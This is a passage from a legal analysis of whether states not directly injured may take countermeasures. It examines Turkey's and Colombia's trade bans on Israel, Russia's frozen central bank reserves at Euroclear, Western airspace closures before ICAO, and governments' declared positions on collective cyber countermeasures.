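A free trade agreement between Turkey and Israel had been in force since 1 May 1997, according to the WTO's *Turkey-Israel (Goods) Summary Fact Sheet* (2007), and both states were bound by GATT. A total ban on imports and exports conflicts with GATT unless an exception applies. The most likely exception is Article XXI, which covers security measures in wars and other international emergencies. Völkerrechtsblog's *Crossfire Commerce* (2024) expected states in Turkey's position to invoke it, and pointed to a transit dispute between Russia and Ukraine that a WTO panel decided in 2019. The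 panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed, but left states wide discretion, subject to good faith, to define their security interests.

The Gaza war was plainly an emergency in Turkey's region, but Turkey's stated reason for the ban concerned the security of Palestinians, not its own. *Sanctions for Justice* (2024), published by TRT World Research Centre, the research arm of a Turkish state broadcaster, defends the ban under the security exception while describing the decision as "fundamentally tied to the human rights violations in Gaza". A lenient panel might accept this defence, perhaps on the ground that a regional war threatens every neighbour. If it did not, Turkey would need to rely on the law of countermeasures, for which GATT offers little support. In 2006 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected Mexico's argument that another GATT exception covered measures meant to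 make the United States comply with a different treaty.

Israel's foreign minister, Israel Katz, accused President Erdoğan of breaking agreements by blocking Israeli trade, DW reported. Two weeks later, the finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, proposed abolishing the free trade agreement and imposing a 100 percent tariff on Turkish goods (Daily Sabah, 2024). Like Yugoslavia in 1998, Israel presented itself as the victim of a treaty breach. If it was right, it could respond with its own countermeasures, within the limits of WTO law.

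In August 2025, Turkey also closed its airspace to Israeli government aircraft, which was retorsion because such aircraft need permission to enter. It kept its trade ban after a ceasefire began in Gaza that October. In February 2026, it tightened the ban with curbs on export certificates, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. FDD warned of friction with the EU because Turkey and Israel both take part in a wider European system for lowering tariffs. Whether Turkey should have lifted its ban by now under Article 53 depends on whether enough aid is entering Gaza, which Israel and the aid agencies dispute.

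Colombia's measure was narrower and had a better legal condition. In August 2024 President Gustavo Petro's government banned coal exports to Israel until it complied with the International Court of Justice's orders in South Africa's genocide case. Israel had bought more than half its coal from Colombia. The orders gave Colombia more to rely on than its own view of the facts, although they were provisional and the Court had not found that Israel committed genocide. The ban conflicted with GATT's rule against export bans and raised questions under a free trade agreement in force since 2020. Colombia has a weaker case than Turkey for invoking a security exception. It could also argue that its coal helped sustain an unlawful occupation and that it had a duty not to assist, but most of the electricity from that coal went to ordinary consumers in Israel. The first decree exempted existing commitments,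 and in August 2025 Petro signed a stricter one after complaining that ships were still leaving.

Malaysia had acted earlier. In December 2023 it closed its ports to Israeli-flagged ships and to the Israeli shipping line ZIM, citing violations of international law and the "massacre" of Palestinians. It also forbade ships bound for Israel to load cargo. A state's ships generally have no right to enter foreign ports unless a treaty grants one, so the port closure was retorsion, subject to any treaty rule against discrimination. The loading ban restricted trade between two WTO members, so it needed an exception under WTO rules or a legal excuse for breaching them.

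Malaysia and Colombia were also among the founders of the Hague Group, which a handful of states formed in January 2025 to coordinate action against Israel. At a conference in Bogotá that July, twelve states pledged to block the supply of arms, military fuel and dual-use goods to Israel, to deny port access to ships carrying them, and to review public contracts that might support the occupation. They relied on the Court's 2024 advisory opinion on the occupied territory and on a General Assembly resolution of September 2024, adopted by 124 votes to 14 with 43 abstentions. They therefore claimed to be performing a legal duty, not taking countermeasures, and most of the promised measures would not have breached any obligation anyway. The pledges also required little of some members, and South Africa, a leading one, continued to sell coal to Israel.

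The EU has a treaty basis for acting against Israel that it lacked for Syria. Its association agreement with Israel makes respect for human rights an essential element, and a party may take appropriate measures if the other fails to fulfil its obligations. In June 2025 the EU's diplomatic service found indications that Israel was in breach. In September the Commission proposed suspending trade concessions, which would have put ordinary WTO tariffs on about 37 percent of Israel's exports to the EU. Member states did not agree to this in 2025. The suspension would have been a measure under the agreement's own terms, so it would not have been evidence about countermeasures.

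Israel denies committing genocide, says it is defending itself against Hamas after the attack of 7 October 2023, and rejects the 2024 advisory opinion. If Israel were right, no measure in this group could be defended as a countermeasure.

| Measure | Classification |
|---|---|
| Arab League: travel bans, end of project funding and central bank dealings | Retorsion, unless a particular agreement required them to continue |
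| Arab League: halt to government trade | Needs an excuse for members of the Arab free trade area, unless an exception applied |
| Arab League: flight ban | Would need an excuse for parties to an air agreement, once applied |
| Arab League and Turkey: freeze of Syrian state assets | Disputed; needs an excuse if immunity covers government orders |
| Turkey on Syria: arms, new credit, cooperation council | Retorsion |
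| EU: suspension of the 1977 agreement with Syria | Needs an excuse |
| Turkey: halt to trade with Israel | Treaty exception arguable; otherwise needs an excuse |
| Colombia: coal export ban | Treaty exception doubtful; otherwise needs an excuse |
| Malaysia: port ban | Retorsion for ships; the loading ban needs an exception or an excuse |
| Hague Group: arms, military fuel, port calls, contracts | Mostly retorsion or GATT's exception for military supplies |
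| EU: proposed suspension of concessions to Israel | The treaty's own clause; not adopted in 2025 |

Non-Western governments use economic pressure on behalf of others, and some of it probably breaks treaties, but none of them openly claimed a right to take countermeasures as a non-injured state. In that respect, their conduct looks much like Western practice.

### The case against "unilateral coercive measures"

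Many of the same governments condemn sanctions in principle. The UN usually calls economic pressure that the Security Council has not authorised "unilateral coercive measures", a term that covers retorsion as well as countermeasures. The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on their effect on human rights almost every year since 1996. In recent years about 130 states have typically voted for it and somewhat more than 50 against, mainly Western states and their allies. Every second year, the Assembly also adopts a separate resolution opposing economic coercion of developing countries. Some 120 to 130 states usually support it, a few vote against, and around 50 abstain, including the EU's members. In June 2025 the Assembly also created an international day against unilateral coercive measures, by 116 votes to 51 with 6 abstentions.

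The objection from sovereign equality is an old one. Dawidowicz recalls that Britain blockaded the port of Piraeus in 1850 because Greece had not compensated a British subject for damage done by a mob. European powers later used force in Latin America, claiming to protect their citizens. Bahrain told the General Assembly's legal committee in 1992 that many small states regarded countermeasures as synonymous with aggression or intervention, and governments raised the fear of abuse again in 2000. Countermeasures now exclude force, but states remain unequal in their ability to use them. Burundi, for example, could not have frozen America's reserves with any significant effect. As Völkerrechtsblog observes, powerful states often use countermeasures against small ones, while the reverse seldom happens.

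A separate complaint is that sanctions are selective. Western governments imposed very heavy sanctions on Russia over Ukraine but mostly spared Israel, and many developing states concluded that those governments were protecting their friends. No rule obliges a state to sanction every violator, so selectivity does not make a particular measure unlawful. But it weakens the claim to act for the international community and makes state practice less consistent, which matters for customary law. The complaint also applies to the Hague Group, since several of its members took no measures against Russia or Syria.

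The most concrete objection is that these measures harm civilians. Alena Douhan, the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, visited Syria in 2022 and called for an end to sanctions that she said were worsening the population's suffering. Exemptions for food and medicine often work badly, because banks refuse even permitted payments to avoid legal risk. It is hard to separate the damage done by sanctions from that done by war and misrule, and Assad's government had a strong interest in blaming the sanctions. Still, Turkey and the Arab League both took the danger seriously enough to exempt essential goods. A countermeasure that deprives people of necessities can also breach Article 50, which does not cover retorsion, though retorsion may do just as much harm.

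These objections do not establish that all economic pressure is unlawful. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the human rights resolution targets measures "not in accordance with international law" without settling which measures those are. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the Court declined to treat the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention.

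Sanctioning states usually reply that they may choose their trading partners. The United States said in 2021 that the human rights resolution challenged states' "sovereign right" to determine their economic relations, and called sanctions a legitimate way to answer violations of international norms. The EU said in 2003 that sanctions should respect WTO rules and the contractual obligations of the state imposing them. These replies defend retorsion well, but they do not justify third-party countermeasures, which by definition breach an obligation. The EU's 2003 statement even counts against such countermeasures, and it is hard to reconcile with how the EU treated its agreement with Syria eight years later.

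Dawidowicz answers the concern about abuse better, finding that states have generally taken such measures over serious breaches that were already widely acknowledged. In Syria's case, the General Assembly, the Human Rights Council and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation were among those that had acknowledged them. If anything, he thinks states have been too passive about atrocities. Oona Hathaway, Maggie Mills and Thomas Poston add, in the Lieber Institute's *The Emergence of Collective Countermeasures* (2023), that banning collective countermeasures would favour strong states, because weak ones can exert pressure only by acting together. The Arab League's sanctions fit that argument reasonably well, but it is less convincing when a coalition of rich states targets a poor one.

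States that vote for the resolutions and also impose such measures themselves may be inconsistent, depending on what they mean by their votes. Malaysia has reportedly said that it does not recognise unilateral sanctions, and a government that holds this view cannot easily defend closing its ports to one country's ships. Bahrain voiced small states' fears in 1992 and approved the measures against Syria in 2011. Botswana told the Security Council in 1996 that the African sanctions on Burundi deserved commendation, but in 2000 it warned against countermeasures by non-injured states. A government that reads the resolutions as condemning only unlawful measures can impose retorsion without contradicting itself. It could also argue that measures the General Assembly has asked for are not unilateral, though the Assembly cannot release a state from a treaty.

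The treaty breaches are the harder cases. If Turkey's or Colombia's exceptions fail, the best remaining defence is the right of non-injured states to take countermeasures, which most supporters of the resolutions have never endorsed and many have attacked. Small states are free to claim this right, as Mongolia did in 2001 when it told the General Assembly's legal committee that it regretted the loss of draft Article 54 and, as a small state, would have liked to keep the option.

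## Russia's frozen central bank reserves

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and several other governments blocked the reserves that Russia's central bank held in their jurisdictions. Russia's finance minister put the total at about $300 billion, nearly half of the country's reserves. None of the earlier sanctions involved such a large sum, and the freeze revived the debate over third-party countermeasures.

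Most of the frozen reserves are in Belgium at Euroclear, a company that holds securities and settles trades for banks and governments worldwide. Euroclear held €204 billion of Russian state assets in September 2026 (Powers, 2026, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*). Common estimates put a little under €30 billion each in Japan and Britain, and only about €4 billion in the United States. The United States could therefore press for confiscation with little risk to its own financial system, while Belgium would face most of the lawsuits.

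On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly deplored the Russian aggression by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Few breaches have been so widely acknowledged, which largely removes the concern that states might act on an accusation nobody else believes. But only some 40 to 50 states imposed sanctions. Most of these were Western, though they also included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. When the Assembly recommended a mechanism for reparation that November, support fell to 94 votes, with 14 against and 73 abstentions.

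Some states condemned the invasion but imposed no sanctions, which is weak evidence of whether they think others may impose them. No state has to join in sanctions without a Security Council decision, and the law of neutrality has long protected the trade of states that stay out of other countries' wars. But their inaction means that only a minority of states have imposed sanctions, and customary international law requires a general practice.

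The governments that sanctioned Russia justified their actions much as sanctioning governments had in earlier cases. The American delegate told the Security Council that the United States and its allies were imposing severe economic costs on Russia, and the EU's delegate called the invasion the biggest aggression in Europe since the Second World War. These are reasons for acting, but not legal grounds for breaking an obligation.

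### Does a freeze breach anything?

A state needs a legal excuse for freezing Russia's reserves only if the freeze breaks an obligation it owes to Russia. The most obvious such obligation is to respect state immunity, which protects a state and its property from the courts of other states. Central bank property is especially well protected. The 2004 UN convention on state immunity lists it among the assets that creditors normally cannot seize to enforce a judgment. The convention is not in force, but courts often use it as a guide to customary law.

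Governments froze the reserves by regulation or executive order, without court orders, and the 2004 UN convention on state immunity covers only measures connected with court proceedings. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law goes further. Tom Ruys argues that immunity applies only to judicial decisions, so an executive freeze cannot violate it. Menno Kamminga finds it incongruous that a central bank should be immune from foreign courts but not from foreign governments, and he points out that some states have objected to freezes of state assets. Philipp Janig examined what states have said about non-judicial measures and concludes that immunity also protects state property from executives and legislatures. On an intermediate view, immunity restricts executives and legislatures only when they act as a court would.

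Ruys's argument fits the treaty text better, while Kamminga's fits its purpose better, because the Bank of Russia is equally unable to use its money whether a judge or a minister has blocked it. But governments have frozen foreign state property by executive order for decades, and the objections that Kamminga and Janig rely on have to be weighed against that practice.

Daniel Franchini thinks that central bank sanctions, apart from any breach of immunity, probably violate several other rules, including those on non-intervention and jurisdiction, as well as human rights and various economic treaties. Where an investment treaty exists, it may impose the most definite obligation. Belgium and Luxembourg signed one with the Soviet Union in 1989, but a 1992 treaty between the United States and Russia never came into force. A freeze could therefore breach an investment treaty if Belgium imposed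 it but not if the United States did.

The International Court of Justice may narrow the dispute in *Iran v. Canada*. Iran sued in 2023, claiming that legislative, executive and judicial measures Canada had taken against it and its property since 2012 violated its immunity under customary law. If the Court holds that a statute or an executive order can violate immunity by itself, the freezes of Russia's reserves will need a legal excuse. If it holds that immunity binds only courts, the freezes may be mere retorsion unless they breach some other rule, and they would then not be evidence of a right to take countermeasures. The Court could also avoid the question by deciding the case on the Canadian court judgments that form part of Iran's complaint.

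### From freezing the money to spending it

| Step | What happens | Does it need an excuse? | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Holders may not carry out the Bank of Russia's instructions | Disputed | Yes, except for income lost in the meantime |
| Use of the interest | The EU takes most of Euroclear's profit on the blocked cash | Only if the profit is Russian property | No, once Ukraine has spent it |
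| Loan against the principal | Euroclear passes the cash to the EU, which lends it to Ukraine | Disputed | Only if somebody refunds Euroclear |
| Confiscation | Russia loses its title to the assets | Yes, on most views | Only by paying Russia an equal sum or reducing its debt |

The freeze meets the ordinary conditions for countermeasures fairly well. Governments can lift it at short notice. European leaders have said the assets should stay blocked until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine, both duties that a countermeasure may enforce. On proportionality, the World Bank and its partners estimated in February 2025 that Ukraine's recovery would cost $524 billion over ten years, far more than the frozen sum. Russia also retained more than half its reserves and kept selling oil, so it would be hard to show that the freeze deprived its population of necessities. A court would still have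 to decide whether to judge the freeze alone or together with the other sanctions on Russia.

The interest arose because many of the blocked assets were bonds. As they matured, cash built up at Euroclear, which could not pay it out and invested it instead. Euroclear does not normally pay its clients interest on such balances. In May 2024 the EU decided to spend the profits on weapons for Ukraine and on the country's defence industry and reconstruction, reasoning that Russia had no right to them. The following month the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from future profits.

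Philippa Webb, a specialist in state immunity, thinks it is unclear whether this complies with international law, because the answer depends on whether the profits belong to Russia. If they do not, the EU has in effect taxed a Belgian company and does not need to justify the scheme as a countermeasure. Russia could answer that the profits exist only because the freeze stops it from investing the money itself, but that is really an objection to the freeze. If the profits do belong to Russia, the scheme is a poor countermeasure, because Ukraine cannot return money it has spent on ammunition and no government has promised to refund Russia if it complies.

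In 2025, the European Commission proposed a plan for using the principal that was designed to stop short of confiscation. Euroclear would have transferred the blocked cash to the EU in exchange for EU debt, and the EU would have lent the money to Ukraine. Ukraine would have repaid the loan only if Russia paid reparations, and the Bank of Russia would have kept its claim against Euroclear throughout.

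Formally, the loan would have taken nothing from Russia beyond what the freeze already had. But Ukraine would have spent the cash, leaving Russia with a claim worth only as much as the guarantees behind it. The loan would have been reversible only if EU governments had been ready to refund the whole sum should Russia comply or win in court. Most of the political argument over the plan was about those guarantees.

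### Can confiscation be a countermeasure?

Kamminga argues that freezing and confiscating the reserves, though otherwise unlawful, are both permissible third-party countermeasures to make Russia halt its aggression. He cites Canada's Special Economic Measures Act, which lets the government confiscate a foreign state's property after a grave breach of international law. A legal opinion written for the EU also defended third-party countermeasures and called the view that they are unlawful "rigid".

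Supporters of confiscation can reasonably answer the objection about reversibility by pointing out that Russia owes Ukraine reparation. A government could hand over the money and credit it against that debt, so Russia would lose nothing it was entitled to keep. Their argument about purpose is also reasonable, because Article 48 lets non-injured states claim reparation for the victim, and Ukraine has asked for the money. This resembles the situation in paragraph 1 of the abandoned draft of 2000, where other states act at the request of an identifiable victim.

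Opponents argue that confiscation is neither temporary nor proportionate and that its wider effects could harm fundamental human rights. The objection that it is not temporary seems to me the strongest legally, because Article 49 describes countermeasures as non-performance "for the time being", and a state that has given the money away is no longer merely withholding performance.

 

Freezing the reserves gives Russia a reason to comply, because it can get the money back. Confiscating them would remove that incentive, and governments would be collecting a debt themselves instead of inducing Russia to pay it. Nobody has yet determined the size of that debt. In December 2025 the EU and 35 states signed a convention to create a claims commission for Ukraine, which would assess it.

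Ingrid Brunk, an American scholar of immunity, thinks that an executive freeze does not violate immunity but that confiscation would, since it generally involves judicial action. In her view, countries very much want to confiscate the reserves and have held back because the law forbids it, and she treats their restraint as *opinio juris*. This is partly plausible, since lawyers reportedly advised the European Commission that confiscation would be unlawful, though mainly under domestic laws. But governments also feared for the euro and for their companies in Russia, so their restraint is as ambiguous as the sanctions that other writers cite for the opposite conclusion.

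The fear of retaliation was well founded. In May 2024, after lawsuits over Western sanctions, Russian courts ordered the seizure of €239 million in assets from Deutsche Bank, about €94 million from Commerzbank and €463 million from UniCredit. China, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia reportedly also opposed confiscation because of the precedent it would set. They may have doubted that confiscation was lawful, or simply worried about their own reserves in Europe.

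The freeze could qualify as a countermeasure if non-injured states have the right to take one. Confiscation would be doubtful even if Ukraine, the injured state, carried it out, because Ukraine would have to explain how a permanent taking is consistent with Article 49. States acting on its behalf can hardly have a broader right.

### The American claim to be injured

In late 2023 the United States tried to avoid the question of third-party countermeasures. According to press reports, it circulated a discussion paper in the G7 proposing that members and other "specially affected" states could seize the reserves as a countermeasure to make Russia end its aggression.

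Article 42 of the 2001 Articles counts a specially affected state as injured. If the United States is specially affected, it may take ordinary countermeasures, and Article 54 does not apply to it.

The claim is weak on the facts. A specially affected state must have suffered in a way that sets it apart from states in general. Poland, which took in more than a million refugees, could make a serious case. The United States could point to higher energy and food prices and to the cost of aiding Ukraine, but the prices rose almost everywhere and the aid was voluntary. If such losses were enough, every large war would make nearly every state an injured state, and the distinction between Articles 42 and 48 would mean very little.

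Article 42's other route to injury, a breach that radically changes every other state's position, suits interdependent obligations such as disarmament. One could argue that aggression by a nuclear-armed permanent member of the Security Council is such a breach, but other states remain bound by the ban on aggression when Russia violates it.

The American paper is still useful evidence of what a government thinks it can defend. In it, the United States spoke openly of countermeasures, which is rare, but claimed an injury when it could have claimed to act for Ukraine. This is consistent with its position in 2000, when it opposed the draft article on third-party countermeasures. Kamminga concedes that the G7 did not describe the freeze as a collective countermeasure.

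### The EU's decisions since late 2025

Under the EU's ordinary sanctions procedure, all members had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so Hungary or Slovakia could have released the reserves with a veto. On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that blocks the return of the reserves to Russia indefinitely. It used an emergency power over economic policy, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires only a qualified majority. The EU's stated reason was that returning the money would help Russia continue the war and cause serious economic difficulties in the EU.

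That ground determines which EU procedure applies, but it cannot release Belgium from an obligation to Russia. It also fits awkwardly with the law of countermeasures, because countermeasures must aim to make the wrongdoer comply, not to protect the economy of the state taking them. The EU can reply that its leaders had tied the release of the assets to the end of the war and to reparation.

A week later the leaders failed to agree on the loan against the principal. Powers reports that Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, was its main opponent, citing legal risk and financial stability. Belgium feared that a court or an arbitral tribunal might order the repayment of money that Ukraine had already spent, and it wanted the other members to share that liability without a cap. It also worried that other central banks would move their reserves out of Europe. The leaders decided instead to borrow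 €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets and reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay it.

In December 2025 the Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in a Moscow court. Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet, puts the claim at €200 billion. In March 2026 the bank asked the EU's courts in Luxembourg to annul the December regulation. According to RAPSI's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026), a report by a Russian legal news agency, the bank argues that the regulation violates its access to justice, its property and the immunity of states and their central banks, and that the EU needed unanimity to adopt it.

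The EU has tried to limit the effect of any judgment the Bank of Russia wins against Euroclear in Moscow. A regulation of 23 July 2026 allows the EU to bar Russian parties from seeking recognition of Russian judgments. Gertsen reports in *ЦБ оспорил в суде ЕС ограничения на признание решений российских судов* that the Bank of Russia challenged this provision in September as interference in that case.

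The case against the December regulation could lead to the legal argument that governments have so far avoided. Because the bank has pleaded immunity, the EU can answer that immunity does not cover a freeze by regulation, that any breach is excused as a countermeasure, or both. By October 2026 the court had allowed twelve member states, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to intervene on the EU's side, over the bank's objections. The twelve include Poland and the Netherlands, which have stated legal views on countermeasures in other settings. Belgium, which holds most of the money, is not on RAPSI's list.

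The plan to use the principal returned in the second half of 2026. Euronews' *Once again, the EU grapples with thorny questions on Russian assets* (2026) described the assets as "back on the table" by late August. Ukraine, several EU governments and members of the European Parliament have pressed for a new attempt since September. On 18 November the Commission proposed to lend Ukraine another €45 billion in 2027. The next day Edwin De Pauw, a managing director of Euroclear, told the Parliament that no suggestion so far had shown how to support Ukraine while protecting financial stability.

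An early agreement looks unlikely. The EU's ambassador to Ukraine, Katarína Mathernová, said in Kyiv that adding the assets to the talks on the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget would make those talks impossible (Shandra (2026), in *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). On 3 December the Russian newspaper Izvestia wrote that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged a lack of progress and that Belgium was still resisting (Fenin (2026), in *Вести счеты*). The reserves therefore remain frozen, and the EU has spent only the profits they generate.

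### The airspace closures and Russia's complaint

The EU closed its airspace to Russian aircraft in the same regulation of 28 February 2022 that blocked the reserves, and Britain, Canada and the United States also closed theirs. Russia responded by banning airlines from 36 countries. These closures are a clearer test of countermeasures by non-injured states than the freeze is, because they can be assessed without first settling how far state immunity extends. Written treaties govern the closures, as they did the European flight ban on Yugoslavia in 1998.

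The main treaty is the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of civil aviation. It recognises each state's sovereignty over its airspace, and scheduled airlines need permission to enter. But Article 9(b) lets a state close its airspace temporarily in an emergency only if it does so without distinction of nationality, and a ban on Russian aircraft alone does not meet that condition. Article 89 frees a state from the convention if it declares a national emergency and notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A government that did not use Article 89 would probably need a legal excuse for the ban.

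On 11 October 2023 Russia brought a complaint against 37 states before ICAO's Council, a body of 36 governments that can decide disputes under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention. The respondents are all 27 EU members, the United States, Canada, Britain, Albania, Iceland, Monaco, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway and Switzerland. Russia alleges breaches of fifteen provisions, according to Kułaga's *Specyfika rozstrzygania sporów lotniczych przez Radę Międzynarodowej Organizacji Lotnictwa Cywilnego*. It complains about the airspace closures, bans on spare parts and insurance, the detention of Russian aircraft abroad and restricted access to weather information.

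The closures would easily meet most of the conditions for a countermeasure. A government can reopen its airspace overnight, and closing it hardly affects basic human rights. The remaining dispute is whether Canada or Monaco, which Russia did not attack, may take a countermeasure at all. The ban on spare parts is harder to defend if it endangers passengers. Russian airlines have had to find parts for more than 700 jets, mostly Airbus and Boeing, by indirect routes, according to Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (2025). But it is less clear that any treaty obliges a state to let its companies sell the parts.

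Russia's papers for ICAO's 2025 assembly called the sanctions "unlawful coercive measures". The Russian Foreign Ministry denied that Russia was asking for relief. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Maria Zakharova's answer to a media question* (2025), Zakharova said Russia was demanding that ICAO make the respondents stop violating the UN Charter and the Chicago Convention. *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal*, an article in *Air and Space Law*, suggests that Russia probably hopes to use the case to win concessions on sanctions.

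No respondent has publicly pleaded countermeasures. Kułaga found in late 2024 that only Lithuania's legal position was known. Lithuania planned to contest the Council's jurisdiction, and if it won on that point, it would not have to justify closing its airspace. The others may well contest jurisdiction too, since respondents have done so in every case before the Council. They could argue, for instance, that Russia did not first negotiate with each of them, as Article 84 requires.

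An earlier case shows that states can raise this defence. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. When Qatar complained to the ICAO Council, they argued that they were taking countermeasures because Qatar supported terrorism and interfered in their affairs, and that the Council had no competence over this wider dispute. The International Court of Justice (2020) held that the Council could hear the case. However, the four states claimed to be injured themselves, which would be harder for most states that Russia might sue.

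The Council is poorly suited to settling the law, because its members vote on their governments' instructions, usually in secret, and it seldom gives reasons. A decision needs 19 votes, and a member that is a party to the dispute cannot vote. By naming 37 states, Russia may have excluded as many as ten members. Either side would then need 19 of the remaining 26 votes, and an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. In June 2024 Russia stopped taking part in another ICAO case, over the shooting down of Flight MH17, because the Council had not excluded twelve members that Russia considered biased.

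A Council of the EU paper (2025) listed the complaint among the items for the ICAO Council's autumn 2025 session, but no decision is publicly known. The losing side can appeal any decision to the International Court of Justice. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records that appeals have already suspended the ICAO Council's decisions on MH17 and on the Ukrainian airliner that Iran shot down in 2020. An appeal in Russia's case could eventually require the respondents to defend the closures on the merits before a court that publishes its reasons.

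## Cyber operations and the legal positions declared since 2019

Governments that impose sanctions seldom give a legal ground for them, but since 2019 several have stated in writing whether they think a non-injured state may take countermeasures. Most did so in papers on how international law applies to cyber operations. Estonia began the discussion on 29 May 2019, when its president, Kersti Kaljulaid, told a conference of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn that Estonia was "furthering the position" that states not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the victim of a malicious cyber operation. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) quotes her as adding that states need a collective response where diplomacy is insufficient but "no lawful recourse to use of force exists".

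A state's allies may help defend it against an armed attack, but few cyber operations do enough damage to count as one. Below that threshold, the victim can take countermeasures, but a small state may have none that would work. It may lack the specialists to break into the attacker's systems, or need them all to repair its own, and it probably holds few foreign assets to freeze. Estonia, which has 1.3 million people and runs most of its public services online, faced this problem in 2007, when a wave of cyberattacks disrupted its banks, media and ministries.

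Costa Rica had a similar experience from April to June 2022, when ransomware paralysed its tax and customs systems. Dias recounts that teachers went unpaid and doctors could not open patients' records. Two criminal groups based in Russia carried out the attacks and demanded $25 million, and one of them called for the government's overthrow. Costa Rica refused to pay and asked the United States, Israel, Spain and Microsoft for technical help. A year later it published one of the broadest endorsements of third-party countermeasures by any government.

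### What governments have said

By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025), found that eleven of them had addressed countermeasures by non-injured states. The other 22 had not, and neither had the African Union or the EU in their common positions. The table also includes governments that gave their views elsewhere, which come from Jackson and Paddeu (2024), in *The Countermeasures of Others*, and Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures: Making Custom Out of Ambiguous Practice?*

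| Government and date | Position | Context |
|---|---|---|
| **For** | | |
| Estonia, 2019 and 2021 | "Furthering the position" in 2019; in 2021, countermeasures "can be either individual or collective" | Cyber operations only |
| Poland, December 2022 | Allowed "in pursuit of general interest", in particular after breaches of peremptory norms | Cyber paper, general rule |
| Italy, 2022 | Custom allows them | Comments to the International Law Commission |
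| Ireland, July 2023 | "Permissible in limited circumstances", in particular after breaches of peremptory norms | Cyber paper, general rule |
| Costa Rica, July 2023 | Allowed after breaches of obligations *erga omnes* "or upon request by the injured State" | Cyber paper, general rule |
| Austria, April 2024 | Allowed after breaches of obligations *erga omnes*, especially if the injured state has asked for help | Cyber paper, general rule |
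| Netherlands, April 2024 | Endorsed its legal advisers' opinion that it may take them after serious breaches | General |
| Colombia, February 2025 | Allowed after breaches of shared obligations, on Delerue's reading | Cyber paper |
| **Against** | | |
| France, 2019 and 2021 | "Collective counter-measures are not authorised" | Cyber paper |
| Canada, April 2022 | "Does not, to date, see sufficient State practice or opinio juris" | Cyber operations only |
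| **Undecided** | | |
| New Zealand, December 2020 | "Open to the proposition" that victims may ask for help "in limited circumstances" | Cyber operations only |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | "Open to States to consider" how the law could accommodate a victim's call for help | Cyber operations only |
| Denmark, July 2023 | Not "fully settled in state practice", but there may be cases where a victim can ask for help | Cyber paper |
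| China, 2007 and later | Wanted Article 54 left out of any treaty; said that states disagree about such measures | General |
| Russia, 2019; Algeria, 2022 | Expressed doubt or noted disagreement | UN General Assembly's legal committee |

Poland and Ireland wrote that custom had changed since 2001, a claim no government had made so plainly in the earlier sanctions cases. The Netherlands was still doubtful in 2022. Six of the eight supporters are EU members. The other two, Costa Rica and Colombia, come from a region with a strong tradition of rejecting this kind of intervention, as Jackson and Paddeu note, so their support is stronger evidence that the idea has spread. The governments that impose the most sanctions have not joined them. The United States preferred to call itself injured by the invasion of Ukraine, and the EU left the question out of its declaration of November 2024, perhaps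 because France and Poland could not have agreed on an answer.

Some of these positions are less definite than they look. Delerue reads Estonia's 2019 statement as a call for a new rule. On that reading, Estonia was closer to the French position than most writers assume, because both governments implied that the right did not yet exist. In 2021 Estonia went further and treated such measures as already lawful. France ruled out countermeasures over "an infringement of another State's rights", which arguably still allows them when the breached obligation was also owed to France. Canada referred only to "collective cyber countermeasures", not to other kinds. France and Canada closed their airspace to Russian aircraft in 2022, and would have to rely on these gaps if they ever defended the closures as countermeasures.

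China is difficult to classify. Jackson and Paddeu count it among the opponents. They are probably right, because China argued in 2000 that only an injured state may take countermeasures and has not withdrawn that view in the statements they cite.

A position limited to cyber operations is weak evidence about sanctions or treaties. But it would be hard to confine the rule to cyber operations, because the 2001 Articles apply to every kind of breach. Dias therefore advises governments to base their cyber positions on general international law and to consider what those positions imply in other areas.

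### Acting in the general interest, at the victim's request or as a helper

Governments often use the term "collective countermeasures" for several different things, and Jackson and Paddeu show that different rules govern them. Suppose that state R's intelligence service shuts down state V's customs computers, that V's ally H wants to respond by disabling servers in R, and that doing so would normally breach H's obligations to R.

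H might claim to act in the general interest, relying on the kind of obligation that R had breached. If the operation was part of a war of aggression or a genocide, R breached an obligation owed to H too, and H has a legal interest under Article 48. Whether H may take countermeasures depends on custom, and Jackson and Paddeu write that "the best that can be said is that the law remains uncertain". Most cyber operations would not breach such an obligation anyway, because states traditionally owe the duties of non-intervention and respect for sovereignty to each other individually. Austria conceded that cyber activities would rarely breach an obligation *erga omnes*, in a paper reproduced by the CCDCOE, the NATO centre in Tallinn. Its example of an activity that might do so was a public online campaign, attributable to a state, calling for violence against an ethnic group in order to destroy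 it.

A non-injured state might rely on the injured state's request to justify countermeasures, whatever obligation the wrongdoing state had breached. Jackson and Paddeu call this a "proxy countermeasure" and find no basis for it in current law. The International Law Commission's 2000 draft mentioned requests, but only for obligations that the wrongdoing state also owed to the state receiving the request. The request limited when that state could take countermeasures and did not give it a right it otherwise lacked.

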